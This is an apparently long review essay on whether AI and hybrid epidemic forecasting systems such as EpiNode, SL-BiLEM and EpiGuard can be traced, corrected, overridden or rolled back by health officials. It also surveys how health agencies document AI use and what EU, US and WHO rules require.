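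Readable models don't need an approximate explanation because the formula people read is the model itself. The usual objection is that they may be less accurate at complex tasks, and researchers have to test this separately for disease forecasts. Another objection is that seeing the formula made lay people in the apartment experiments worse at correcting its mistakes.

But the same formula was useful to the researchers, who saw that it gave too much weight to bathrooms and used this to choose apartments that would produce bad predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that this would have been harder with a black box. In a health department, the analysts who approve a model would have time to study its formula like this. Officials who read the weekly forecast might gain more from a plain warning that this week's data are unusual.

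## Tests of forecasting systems built to be traced and corrected

Some recent forecasting systems show officials the steps behind a forecast, such as an estimated transmission rate or the reports behind a warning. In principle, this makes the systems open to intervention, meaning that officials can question, correct, override, roll back or switch off a system and know what effect that will have. Developers have tested the forecasts' accuracy thoroughly, but have done much less to test whether anyone can use the visible steps to find and correct a fault.

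### A neural network inside epidemic equations

A hybrid epidemic model uses a neural network to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how fast a disease is spreading. Standard epidemic equations then turn these estimates into a forecast. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, present a hybrid called EpiNode. Its equations are those of a compartmental model, with susceptible people (S), infected people (I) and people who have recovered and are immune for a while (R):

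change in S = −β × S × I + δ × R

change in I = β × S × I − γ × I

change in R = γ × I − δ × R

Here β is the transmission rate, γ the recovery rate and δ the rate at which people lose immunity. Suppose 60% of a population is susceptible and 2% is infected, with a weekly β of 1.5 and γ of 0.7. In a simple one-week step, new infections add 1.5 × 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.8% of the population and recoveries remove 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4%, so the infected share rises to 2.4%. With a β of 1.0, the infected share would fall to 1.8%. An official who doubts a forecast can see whether it depends on an implausible transmission rate.

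EpiNode first splits the past infection curve into a slow trend, a seasonal pattern and the remaining irregular changes. A separate neural network models each part, and another network combines their outputs into the three rates. The last step keeps each rate within a range the developers chose, such as 0.5 to 2.5 for β.

The model had the lowest error on four synthetic datasets and on real data about flu-like illness in eight southeastern US states. On the real data, its root mean squared error (a measure that gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.0093, against 0.0209 for the next best model in the main comparison. It also put the flu peak in the right week on average, while five of the other models put it 28 weeks late. However, the competing models ran with default settings, and the main result is for one region.

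The equations alone do not explain this success. Su and colleagues also tried a simpler hybrid that used the same equations but did not split the curve. It reproduced synthetic epidemics well but failed on real flu data with several waves.

The visible rates are less reliable than the forecasts. On synthetic data, where the true rates are known, EpiNode got the direction of change right 66.7% of the time for transmission, 50.6% for recovery and 41.3% for loss of immunity. Guessing would give about 50%. The paper also reports that the estimated rates fell within the true ranges, but this is weak evidence because the model cannot produce rates outside its preset limits.

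EpiNode also assumes that nobody is immune. That is unrealistic for flu, so the estimated rates may have to compensate. An official could still replace a doubtful rate and rerun the equations, but the experiments did not test manual changes. The model gives a single forecast without a range, and it does not represent public health measures.

### Splitting transmission into separate causes

A single transmission rate does not show why transmission changed. In Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, the model multiplies a baseline rate by three factors, for official restrictions, news coverage and people's own caution:

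transmission = baseline × policy factor × media factor × caution factor

Each factor equals 1 minus the product of its input and the largest reduction that input can cause. Suppose baseline transmission is 0.50 and restrictions can cut it by up to 60%. At a strictness of 0.5, the policy factor is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the media and caution factors are 0.9 and 0.8, transmission is 0.50 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.25. If someone entered a strictness of 0.9 by mistake, the result would be 0.17. An analyst can find that entry, correct it and rerun the model.

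A small neural network learns the caution factor from case counts, under three constraints. Caution cannot fall as risk rises, it must change smoothly, and it cannot jump by more than a set amount in a day. Removing the constraints raised the forecast error by 33% on the Illinois data described below.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on a 14-day COVID-19 outbreak on a cruise ship, a 14-day flu outbreak at a British boarding school in 1978, and COVID-19 in an Illinois school district. The table shows the root mean squared error in cases for five of the eight models.

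| Model | Cruise ship | Boarding school | Illinois schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic equations, constant transmission | 102.2 | 59.7 | 22.5 |
| Same equations, lower transmission above a case threshold | 45.1 | 18.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network (TCN) | 38.3 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Another hybrid (EARTH) | 52.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SL-BiLEM | 34.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

SL-BiLEM clearly outperformed the other methods only at the boarding school. On the ship and in Illinois, the difference between it and the best alternative was smaller than the variation between test periods. In Illinois, a simple threshold rule that anyone can follow did slightly better than SL-BiLEM. Two of the three outbreaks lasted only two weeks, which left very few days to forecast.

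A separate experiment tested the models on a sudden change of policy by training them on periods with mild restrictions and then having them forecast a strict lockdown. The neural network had been the most accurate model before the change, but its error rose by 1,142%, compared with 53% for SL-BiLEM.

The researchers also damaged the input data on purpose, which is the closest any of these tests came to a faulty feed.

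| Fault in the data | Increase in SL-BiLEM's error | Increase in the neural network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of observations missing | 4% | 28% |
| Reports two days late | 18% | 38% |
| Random errors of up to 20% | 33% | 51% |

These results show that the model tolerates some faults, but they do not show that anyone would notice those faults. The test did not include a source whose figures were always too low, as when hospitals conceal admissions. A model that tolerates errors well could even make such a source harder to find.

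SL-BiLEM can also estimate what would have happened under a different policy. In 27 synthetic experiments with known answers, its estimate of the policy's effect was always within 15% of the truth. But changing the baseline transmission rate by 20% altered the estimated effect by as much as 114%. The ranking of the policies stayed the same in 95% of these checks, so the model is better suited to comparing policies than to predicting how many cases each would prevent.

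### The accuracy cost of readable models

People often assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024), in *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box* *Counterparts?*, tested this on 110 datasets, 41 with numeric outcomes and 69 with yes-or-no outcomes. Their own readable method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, adds up the weighted effects of the inputs. It chooses the weights by minimising:

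squared prediction error + λ × sum of (penalty × size of weight)

The penalty removes inputs that contribute little. It is heavier for complicated terms, such as the combined effect of two inputs. Ten inputs form 45 possible pairs, so a method that penalized pairs and single inputs equally would tend to pick up many chance patterns. The constant λ sets the penalty's overall strength.

The next table shows how often each method came within 5% of the best result for a dataset.

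| Method | Numeric outcomes | Yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-ranked lasso | 61.5% | 78.8% |
| Random forest | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 46.2% | 71.2% |
| Neural network | 35.9% | 56.1% |

Readable models therefore lost little accuracy in most cases. But for numeric outcomes, random forests were the best method twice as often as the lasso (35.9% against 17.9%), and the lasso sometimes failed badly. In one dataset, the outcome depended on whether the sum of five inputs was even. The lasso did no better than guessing, while the random forest and the neural network were almost perfect. In a sleep apnoea dataset, the lasso explained 38% of the variation and the random forest 96%. Peterson and colleagues found that the software had discarded the useful combinations of inputs before fitting. When they changed the setting that caused this, the lasso performed about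 as well as the random forest.

The benchmark supports trying a readable model first and comparing it with a black box. It does not show which is better for epidemic forecasting, because the datasets had fewer than 10,000 rows and at most 50 inputs, and the methods did not forecast time series. The developers of the winning method ran the test themselves and barely tuned the competitors.

Evidence from epidemic surveys is mixed. *TRENDGNN* (Tian and Srivastava, 2025) forecasts 26 survey measures, such as mask wearing and reported illness, in 26 US states. Its model links measures with similar trends in a graph, so a reader can see which ones inform a forecast. Four weeks ahead, its average error was 0.1165, against 0.1353 for a transformer, a type of large neural network, but a version with randomly chosen links scored 0.1219. Most of the improvement over the transformer therefore came from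 using a graph at all, and less than a third came from links a reader can interpret. One week ahead, a standard statistical model was more accurate than the graph model.

### Evidence trails in language-model systems

Language models can use information that does not fit into an equation, such as a school closure announced in a bulletin. Developers have the models record what information they used and how they interpreted it, so that the models' influence on a forecast is visible.

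In Chae, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents*, the system forecasts hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. One language model reads weather data, school calendars, official bulletins and medical guidance. Each week it records an impact score from −1 (conditions should reduce cases) to 1 (conditions should increase them). It adds a confidence score, a short summary and notes on the main risks. A second language model combines this record with past cases and gives a central forecast and an uncertainty score. A fixed formula then sets the width of the range:

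standard deviation = forecast × recent volatility × (1 + uncertainty score)

For a forecast of 20 cases, a volatility of 0.3 and an uncertainty score of 0.5, the last step gives a standard deviation of 9, which anyone can check by hand.

Chae and colleagues tested the system on 33 weeks of hospital visits in Lishui, China, and 90 weeks of hospital admissions in Hong Kong. The table gives the average error in cases and the share of outcomes that fell inside the 90% range, which should be about 90%.

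| Model | Lishui: error | Lishui: inside range | Hong Kong: error | Hong Kong: inside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditable system with Qwen3 | 4.12 | 100% | 3.95 | 91% |
| Auditable system with GPT-5.1 | 4.42 | 85% | 3.49 | 88% |
| TimesFM, a general forecasting model | 3.97 | 94% | 3.67 | 86% |
| Prophet, a statistical model | 4.68 | 32% | 3.49 | 40% |

The evidence trail did not make the system much less accurate than its competitors, but it brought no clear gain in accuracy over TimesFM. All the Lishui forecasts were poor. Weekly visits there averaged 5.3 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so a constant forecast of 5.3 would have had a root mean squared error of about 4.8, compared with 5.7 for the best model. However, nobody could have known that average in advance.

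The paper traces one bad forecast in detail. On 8 July 2024, cases had been rising sharply and the summer school holiday was starting. The researchers ran the system with three different language models.

| Language model | Impact score | Forecast | Cases a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.4 | 35 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.4 | 48 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.6 | 46 | 25 |

The notes from all three versions treat the holiday as a reason for cases to fall. Chae and colleagues conclude that the forecasts differ because the models interpreted the holiday differently. The scores only partly support this. Two versions gave the same score, but their forecasts differed by 13 cases, and the version with the most negative score did not give the lowest forecast. Much of the difference may have arisen in the second language model, which turns the record into a number through a process nobody can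 inspect. No experiment had health staff use these records to look for errors.

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that covers more than 50 diseases. The platform regularly checks official sources, such as the Chinese and US disease control agencies. It stores the source, retrieval time and latest reporting period, and identifies revisions to earlier figures. If there is enough past data, it tests more than 30 forecasting models on the most recent weeks, uses the best one and names it in the report.

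A fixed rule then sets the warning level. The highest level applies if the latest figure is in the top tenth of past values, or if the forecast exceeds the past maximum. Officials can check this by hand. But when there is little or no past data, a language model chooses the level from the available reports.

EpiGuard outperformed the next best complete system by an average of 9.68% on Chinese data and 14.04% on US data. But a single model, Toto 2.0, did better than EpiGuard on the Chinese data, and another, Moirai 2.0, roughly matched it on the US data. A health department could therefore get similar accuracy from one fixed model, which would be easier to trace than a system whose choice among 30 models may change from week to week.

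Wei and colleagues support their claim of traceability with examples. In one, measles reappeared in Oklahoma after 74 weeks without a case, and the records pointed to recent cases in three states with many flights to Oklahoma. This is a plausible lead, though the researchers say such links do not prove how the disease spread.

EpiGuard checks each report for missing fields, invalid values and forecasts without supporting data. If a report passes, the platform saves the procedure that produced it for later use. These checks cannot show whether a report's warning was right, so the platform could save and repeat a faulty procedure. The paper's workflow has no step where an official approves a report.

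European researchers give people a larger role. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports exploratory work in which AI combined scattered outbreak reports faster than manual review. The centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. In a related technical report in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues (2026) also leave final responsibility with people.

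*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a small randomised trial in Japan in which five experienced reviewers extracted information from articles about mpox. They took 27.5 minutes on average with a language model's summary and 34.5 minutes without one. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, but with only 20 completed tasks, the 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

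The reviewers' accuracy was perfect, but the task was easy. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, object that the abstracts alone contained all the answers and that no required field was for a numerical result. A surveillance system has to get case counts, dates and places right, and this trial did not fully test whether one can.

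Developers can also instruct a language model to base its claims on the evidence it is given. The prompts in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) require every descriptive claim in an outbreak report to be attributable to the supplied records, and they instruct the model to state what is missing. These instructions make checking easier, but someone still has to compare the claims with the records.

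### Tracing a county forecast to one faulty feed

An invented example shows which records a department needs. A county's model forecasts next week's flu admissions from three inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Its forecast rose from 80 last week to 104 this week.

| Input | Weight | Last week's value | Contribution | This week's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 80 | 32 |
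| Emergency visits for flu | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 320 | 64 |
| Wastewater reading | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| **Forecast** | | | **80** | | **104** |

The whole increase comes from emergency visits. This could be the start of a real wave, because emergency visits often rise before hospital admissions do. The analyst therefore has to trace the figure to its source.

| Record | What the analyst finds |
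|---|---|
| Log of published forecasts | The forecast of 104, with its model version and data snapshot |
| Approved model and stored snapshot | A rerun also gives 104, so nobody changed the model or the published number |
| Visits by hospital | One hospital rose from 120 to 240, and the others stayed at 80 in total |
| Log of incoming files | Two identical files arrived from that hospital, and the system loaded both |
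| Version log of the import software | A technician installed a new version the day before, which no longer rejects duplicates |
| The hospital's own register | 120 visits |

The analyst saves a corrected dataset with 200 visits, keeps the original, and reruns the model. The forecast falls to 80. The department publishes the new figure with a note on who changed what and why. It also restores the previous import software so the fault doesn't return next week, and uses the logs to find every other forecast that used the duplicated file, such as one for the whole state.

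Each input's contribution is easy to read because this model is a simple sum. If it were a neural network and the analyst had only black-box access, they could reset one input at a time to last week's value and rerun the forecast. In this example, the forecast would fall to 80 only when they reset the emergency visits.

EpiGuard's evidence trail starts with a record of which official figures it downloaded and when. If a health department had already published visit counts that included one hospital's file twice, the trail would correctly show where the figures came from, but not that the file had been double-counted.

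### Overrides, reruns, rollback and fallback

Correcting the input is better than overwriting the forecast, because the correction then reaches every later calculation. One of the SL-BiLEM experiments suggests how much human correction can help. The model's inputs include a rating of how strict each policy is, which can come from people, a language model or hand-written rules. Forecast error was 14% higher with the language model's ratings than with people's, 43% higher with the rules, and 116% higher with no policy information. Replacing the language model's ratings with human ones would have cut the error by about 12%. However, the people were labelling documents for a study, and officials with a weekly deadline might be less careful.

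A rerun is a reliable check only if the same inputs give the same result. Chae and colleagues ran the hand, foot and mouth system five times on identical data, and its average error varied from run to run. A department that uses such a system has to save the language model's outputs as well as its inputs. In Wang and colleagues' SL-BiLEM, the language model only extracts events from text, and the system stores those events so that an analyst can repeat the later calculations exactly.

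Fallback means switching to a simpler method when part of a system fails. The hand, foot and mouth study provides indirect evidence for it, because the researchers removed parts of the system and measured the effect in Lishui.

| Version | Average error | Outcomes inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.12 | 100% |
| No school calendar | 6.70 | 52% |
| No interpretation of outside information at all | 4.62 | 88% |

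Losing the school calendar hurt the forecasts far more than switching off the first language model. If the calendar feed had failed, officials would have done better to stop using outside information than to keep running the system without the calendar. The result covers only 33 weeks in one city, and the researchers did not present it as a test of fallback. But it suggests that departments should decide in advance which missing inputs will trigger a switch to a simple method. That method also has to run alongside the main one, so that officials know how accurate it is before they need it.

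Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model, software or procedure. It helps when a recent change caused the fault, as with the import software in the county example, but restoring an old model does not correct a false hospital report. It also requires a working copy of the old version. Wei and colleagues describe how EpiGuard updates its saved procedures after successful tasks, but not how an operator would restore an earlier one. Software teams routinely roll back changes, but the descriptions of these epidemic forecasting systems include no measurements of how quickly officials could do so or how much it would improve the forecasts.

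### Human judgement and Eva

Officials can also adjust a forecast because they know something the model doesn't. The closest evidence on this comes from people who made their own forecasts. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected predictions from researchers and volunteers. Two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast had a WIS 11% lower than the model ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths, and the human forecasters were generally too confident. Deaths follow cases with a delay, which gives models a clear signal, whereas case numbers depend more on behaviour and policy. The result supports combining human and model forecasts but does not show that changing a finished forecast by hand improves it.

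In summer 2020, Greece used an AI system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19, as Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, and Eva estimated the infection rate for groups of similar travellers from recent test results. It assigned most tests to groups with high estimated rates and some to groups for which it had little data. The researchers estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have.

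The team chose a statistical method that it could explain to officials. Testing a group with a low estimated rate can look wasteful, so the team could point to the wide margin of error and explain that the true rate might be much higher. A government committee also used Eva's estimates when deciding which countries' travellers needed a negative test before arrival.

Each day's test results showed whether Eva's estimates had been right, an advantage that most forecasting systems lack. The figure of 1.85 measures how well Eva chose whom to test, not whether officials ever improved on its choices or would have noticed a fault in its data.

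## What health agencies document and what the rules require

Eva's designers described its method, results and use in a scientific journal, but few AI systems in public health have such a record. The law does little to change this. The EU's rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and even then they probably won't cover an ordinary epidemic forecast.

### Published accounts of AI in use

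Harrison (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, searched four databases for accounts of how public health staff in high-income countries had used AI. The search covered January 2020 to July 2025 and excluded outbreaks. Of 5,400 records, eight reports met the criteria. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, and two about synthesizing research evidence. Only one involved forecasting, and it predicted demand for health services. Most of the reports included no rigorous test of whether the tool worked.

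*Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI that had informed decisions by elected officials or senior health officials. It found seven studies among 13,239 records from 2014 to 2024, all about COVID-19. Two dealt with vaccination and five with measures such as contact tracing, quarantine and travel restrictions. Five studies were purely descriptive, one combined a literature review with interviews, and only the study of a Chilean dashboard had an observational or quasi-experimental design.

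Three of the seven studies documented little about how the AI's output had affected policy. A Malaysian study, for example, predicted case numbers to support movement restrictions but gave few details of how the government had used the predictions. If a prediction had been badly wrong, a reader could not have told whether it had led to a lockdown.

The review by Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues covers far more studies (67), but many of these are reviews or proposals for systems. One is a risk model for heart disease, although the review is about infectious disease. The team also searched only one database.

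These reviews show that outsiders have little evidence about how well agencies' AI tools work. The reviews do not reliably show how many agencies use such tools, because health departments have little reason to write journal articles about routine software. CDC, for example, uses NewsScape but has not published the studies behind its performance figures.

### What health departments report

In ASTHO's survey, six state and territorial agencies (14%) used AI for anomaly detection, disease surveillance or prediction. ASTHO credits systems in states such as Minnesota and California with identifying outbreaks weeks earlier than traditional methods, but cites no evaluation of them.

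A quarter of the agencies had no AI policy. Among those that did, 81% had policies covering data governance, privacy and security, 50% covered transparency and explainability, and 34% covered bias. An agency's policy can therefore protect patient data without requiring anyone to check whether a forecast is less accurate for some counties than for others.

Local departments seem to have even less oversight. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports on a survey that 54 of the state's 111 districts answered. Of these, 83% knew of AI use among their staff, but only 28% had a written policy. Nearly half (48%) had no formal IT or legal approval for AI, and a third had no clear person in charge of decisions about it.

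The share of districts using AI across the whole state could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the districts that did not answer used it, to 92%, if all of them did. Most of the districts with AI relied on free tools, so the figures describe general office use more than disease forecasting.

None of these surveys reports how many departments can test a supplier's model, for example by rerunning an old forecast, but other evidence is not encouraging. Suppliers regularly approach the heads of Ohio's districts, and the state's association of health commissioners is still developing a tool to help them assess the products. More than 60% of US local health departments had no staff dedicated to informatics, according to 2024 figures from PR Newswire.

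AI training is also scarce among people who investigate outbreaks. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, a 2024 survey of field epidemiology fellows in Canada, the United States and Europe, found that only 20% had received any, and 42% did not know whether their institution had an AI policy.

### A checklist applied to six systems

Checklists could help departments with few specialists, but the result depends on who fills them in. In *AI-Y*, Hswen, Naslund and colleagues (2025) applied ten criteria to six health-related uses of AI, including dementia care in Sweden and tuberculosis diagnosis. None of the six involved forecasting outbreaks. They rated each use as satisfactory, not satisfactory or unknown on each criterion.

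Their summary describes widespread problems with transparency, yet they rated five of the six systems satisfactory on it. Only a weather model from Google DeepMind failed. Their entire justification for the dementia system's rating is that "the AI model is transparent." The tuberculosis system passed because it labels X-rays with its own grading, which is an output, not an explanation.

The raters co-wrote the paper, and at least one rated a model that their own team had retrained. Of the 60 ratings, 16 were "unknown", including half of the ratings for commercial interests. An "unknown" may be the most useful rating for a health department, because it shows what to ask the supplier before signing a contract.

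### Epidemic forecasts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. It bans some practices and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including any system intended for a use on a fixed list. A system that forecasts epidemics is not high-risk merely because many lives may depend on it.

The closest entry on the list covers emergency services. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a forecasting system falls under this entry only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency responders. The draft illustrates the boundary with natural disasters:

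- A system that models how a wildfire might spread is not high-risk.
- A system that predicts the fire's path and recommends where to send staff to contain it is high-risk.
- A system that helps to plan where to place firefighters before a fire is exempt if human analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its assessment.

A weekly forecast of flu admissions is probably not high-risk if officials use it for general planning, but a system that uses the same forecast to dispatch ambulances probably is. This is an inference by analogy, because the forecasting examples in the draft EU guidelines do not include epidemics. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

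Other entries could cover systems that make decisions about individuals. Under the draft, for example, a system that ranks people for scarce home care is high-risk. The list also includes systems that assess health risks posed by people entering the EU, so a system like Eva might count as high-risk even though an ordinary forecast would not.

A supplier cannot avoid the rules by having an official approve each output, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It also cannot avoid them by selling the forecast and the dispatch tool as separate modules if they are meant to work together, because the Commission would assess them as one system.

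### Delays and missing standards

The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The EU set these dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

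One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official EU standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal duty. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only bought time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus left this problem largely unsolved. For epidemic forecasting, the objection that the Act demands too little is at least as strong, since the most common kind of forecast probably falls outside these duties altogether.

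### US federal requirements

US federal requirements for agencies' own AI come largely from the White House. Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, required agencies to list their uses of AI and, where practicable, to document inputs and outputs so that others could trace them.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-25-21, giving agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer.

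A forecast that CDC officials weigh alongside other evidence may not count as a principal basis for a decision, so the memo, like the EU list, could fail to cover ordinary forecasts. The memo also does not bind state or county health departments, which receive much of the surveillance data first.

Under the memo, agencies that lack access to a supplier's model or data can test the system by querying it, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. They therefore need at most black-box access, but a supplier that runs the test itself learns what the agency is checking.

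The table compares what the two sets of rules require, taking the US memo as OMB issued it in 2025.

| Duty | EU: high-risk AI | US federal agencies: high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | Document where the data came from and how the developer prepared them | Assess whether the data are good enough and suitable |
| Logs | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | No separate duty |
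| Testing by group | Check for bias and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups | No separate duty |
| Human override | Let people disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | Provide human oversight and a fail-safe |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents to a national authority | Monitor for harm, with no separate duty to report incidents |
| Enforcement | National market surveillance authorities, which can impose fines | The agency's own officials and OMB |

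Even the EU duties would not guarantee that a forecast is traceable. The Act requires a description of the data but not a snapshot of it for every forecast date. The six-month period for keeping logs is also short. Bracher and Funk's re-analysis of ERA appeared in 2026 and covered forecasts for the 2024/25 season. The re-analysis would not have been possible if the Hub had kept its dated files for only six months.

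### WHO guidance and national oversight

WHO's 2021 guidance on AI ethics sets out six principles, including transparency, accountability, equity and human control over health decisions, but WHO has no power to impose them on health departments. In *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*, Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026), who work at WHO's European office and the European Commission, call such principles "supersoft", a step below ordinary non-binding guidelines. They add that ethical principles for AI often describe the goal without explaining how to reach it.

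Enforcement therefore falls to national governments, and many have not prepared for it. Adib and colleagues surveyed 50 of the 53 countries in WHO's European Region between June 2024 and March 2025.

| Measure | Countries that had it |
|---|---|
| Minimum standards for data accountability | 23 |
| Policy on buying, developing and using AI in health | 13 |
| Agency that monitors AI in health care | 12 |
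| Complaints process for people affected by AI | 5 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on existing ones | 4 |

The questions concerned health care in general, countries may have interpreted the terms differently, and some will have acted since. But *Mapping AI regulation in health care*, an index of health-AI policies as of 1 January 2026, found a similar pattern worldwide. More than a hundred bodies had issued policies, most of them advisory and focused on transparency. Expectations about documentation were growing faster than clear, enforceable rules.

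### How much explanation to demand

Adam and colleagues want requirements for explanation to depend on the consequences of a system's output. They would accept a complex model that nobody can fully interpret if it predicts well and people can validate and review it. They ask for "meaningful transparency", which covers the model's purpose, data sources, limits, uncertainty and performance across groups, and the basis for the human decision. They are stricter about opaque predictions that directly affect individuals or access to care.

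In their paper on AI in government decisions, Campbell and colleagues call for broader disclosure, including performance reported separately by characteristics such as ethnicity, income, language and location, with a minimum standard for every group. They also want independent audits, and they want agencies to publish the findings and the steps taken to fix any problems.

According to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue in a 2026 commentary that public health systems cannot ethically adopt industry-driven AI in its current state. They say agencies are introducing tools haphazardly and that both suppliers and agencies often play down the risks. Their examples include chatbots and personalised health advice, so the argument applies less directly to a forecast that experts read alongside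 other evidence.

Adam and Campbell both want to know how a model performs for different groups. They differ mainly on how much an agency must publish when a system affects people only indirectly. Campbell's minimum standard for every group would be hard to apply to small populations. In the DemOpts study, for instance, Asian residents were the largest group in only six counties, too few to estimate the error reliably.

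Adam's approach has a different weakness, because the consequences of a forecast can change after a department buys it. Suppose a department uses a forecast to plan staff training, and the supplier keeps few records because little depends on it. In a severe winter, officials start using the same forecast to decide which hospitals receive spare ventilators. If the forecast is wrong, nobody can recover the data behind it.

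It makes sense to give more detailed explanations when the stakes are higher but to keep basic records in every case, because an analyst with the data snapshot and the model version can still calculate Shapley values months later.

### Reasons for withholding details

Suppliers most often keep details of their software secret for commercial reasons, since a competitor could copy published code and take their customers. Hswen and colleagues note that intellectual property and business interests often limit what outsiders can learn about proprietary software, but that open-source tools can also be poorly documented.

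This reason does not justify withholding everything. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in a commercial risk score without seeing its code, because they had the inputs, the scores and the outcome it was trained to predict. A supplier could give a health department the same information under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the authorities that enforce it demand a high-risk system's documentation and, under certain conditions, its source code, but requires them to keep trade secrets confidential.

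Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding data. If a rural county reports one case of a rare disease in a person over 80, neighbours may be able to identify the patient. Campbell and colleagues also warn that health data can leak through an insecure network or misuse by someone with authorised access. An agency can keep the snapshot private and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so an auditor with access to the snapshot could check that nobody had altered it.

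Security can justify withholding details that would help an attacker, such as Google's list of flu searches. But secrecy also excludes people who might find a fault before an attacker does, so security is a better argument against publication than against confidential inspection.

A health department has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. For a forecasting system, it could ask for:

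- a dated copy of every forecast, with the model version and input data
- notice before the supplier changes the model
- the right to have an independent auditor rerun past forecasts
- errors broken down by place and, where the data allow, by group
- prompt notice of any fault that may have affected a published forecast

A small county may have too little buying power to insist on these terms. Several counties could negotiate together, or a state could write a standard contract, much as Ohio's health commissioners are developing a shared tool for assessing suppliers.

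### Responsibility for a wrong forecast

Responsibility for an error can be hard to assign. In the county whose system counted one hospital's visits twice, the hospital, a technician and the department all contributed to the error. If a supplier had run the whole system and refused access, officials would have known only that the forecast was wrong.

Adam and colleagues warn that in such cases the blame may fall on the person who used the system, even if that person had no way to find the fault. They use the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An official who has five minutes to approve a forecast and no access to its data is in this position. They argue that oversight is meaningful only if officials have the training and authority to challenge a system and a procedure for correcting it.

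Only four European countries have liability standards or guidance, which suggests that clear legal answers are rare. Even with such rules, a person who was harmed would have to link the harm to one forecast among the many things officials considered. This would be very difficult without records of what officials saw and why they acted.

Departments can at least decide in advance who is responsible for what. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* has agencies ask who is accountable if an AI-supported decision causes harm and whether they keep an up-to-date list of their AI tools. Its developers illustrate it with a syndromic surveillance system. In Ohio, the third of responding districts with no clear decision-maker for AI would struggle to say who is accountable.
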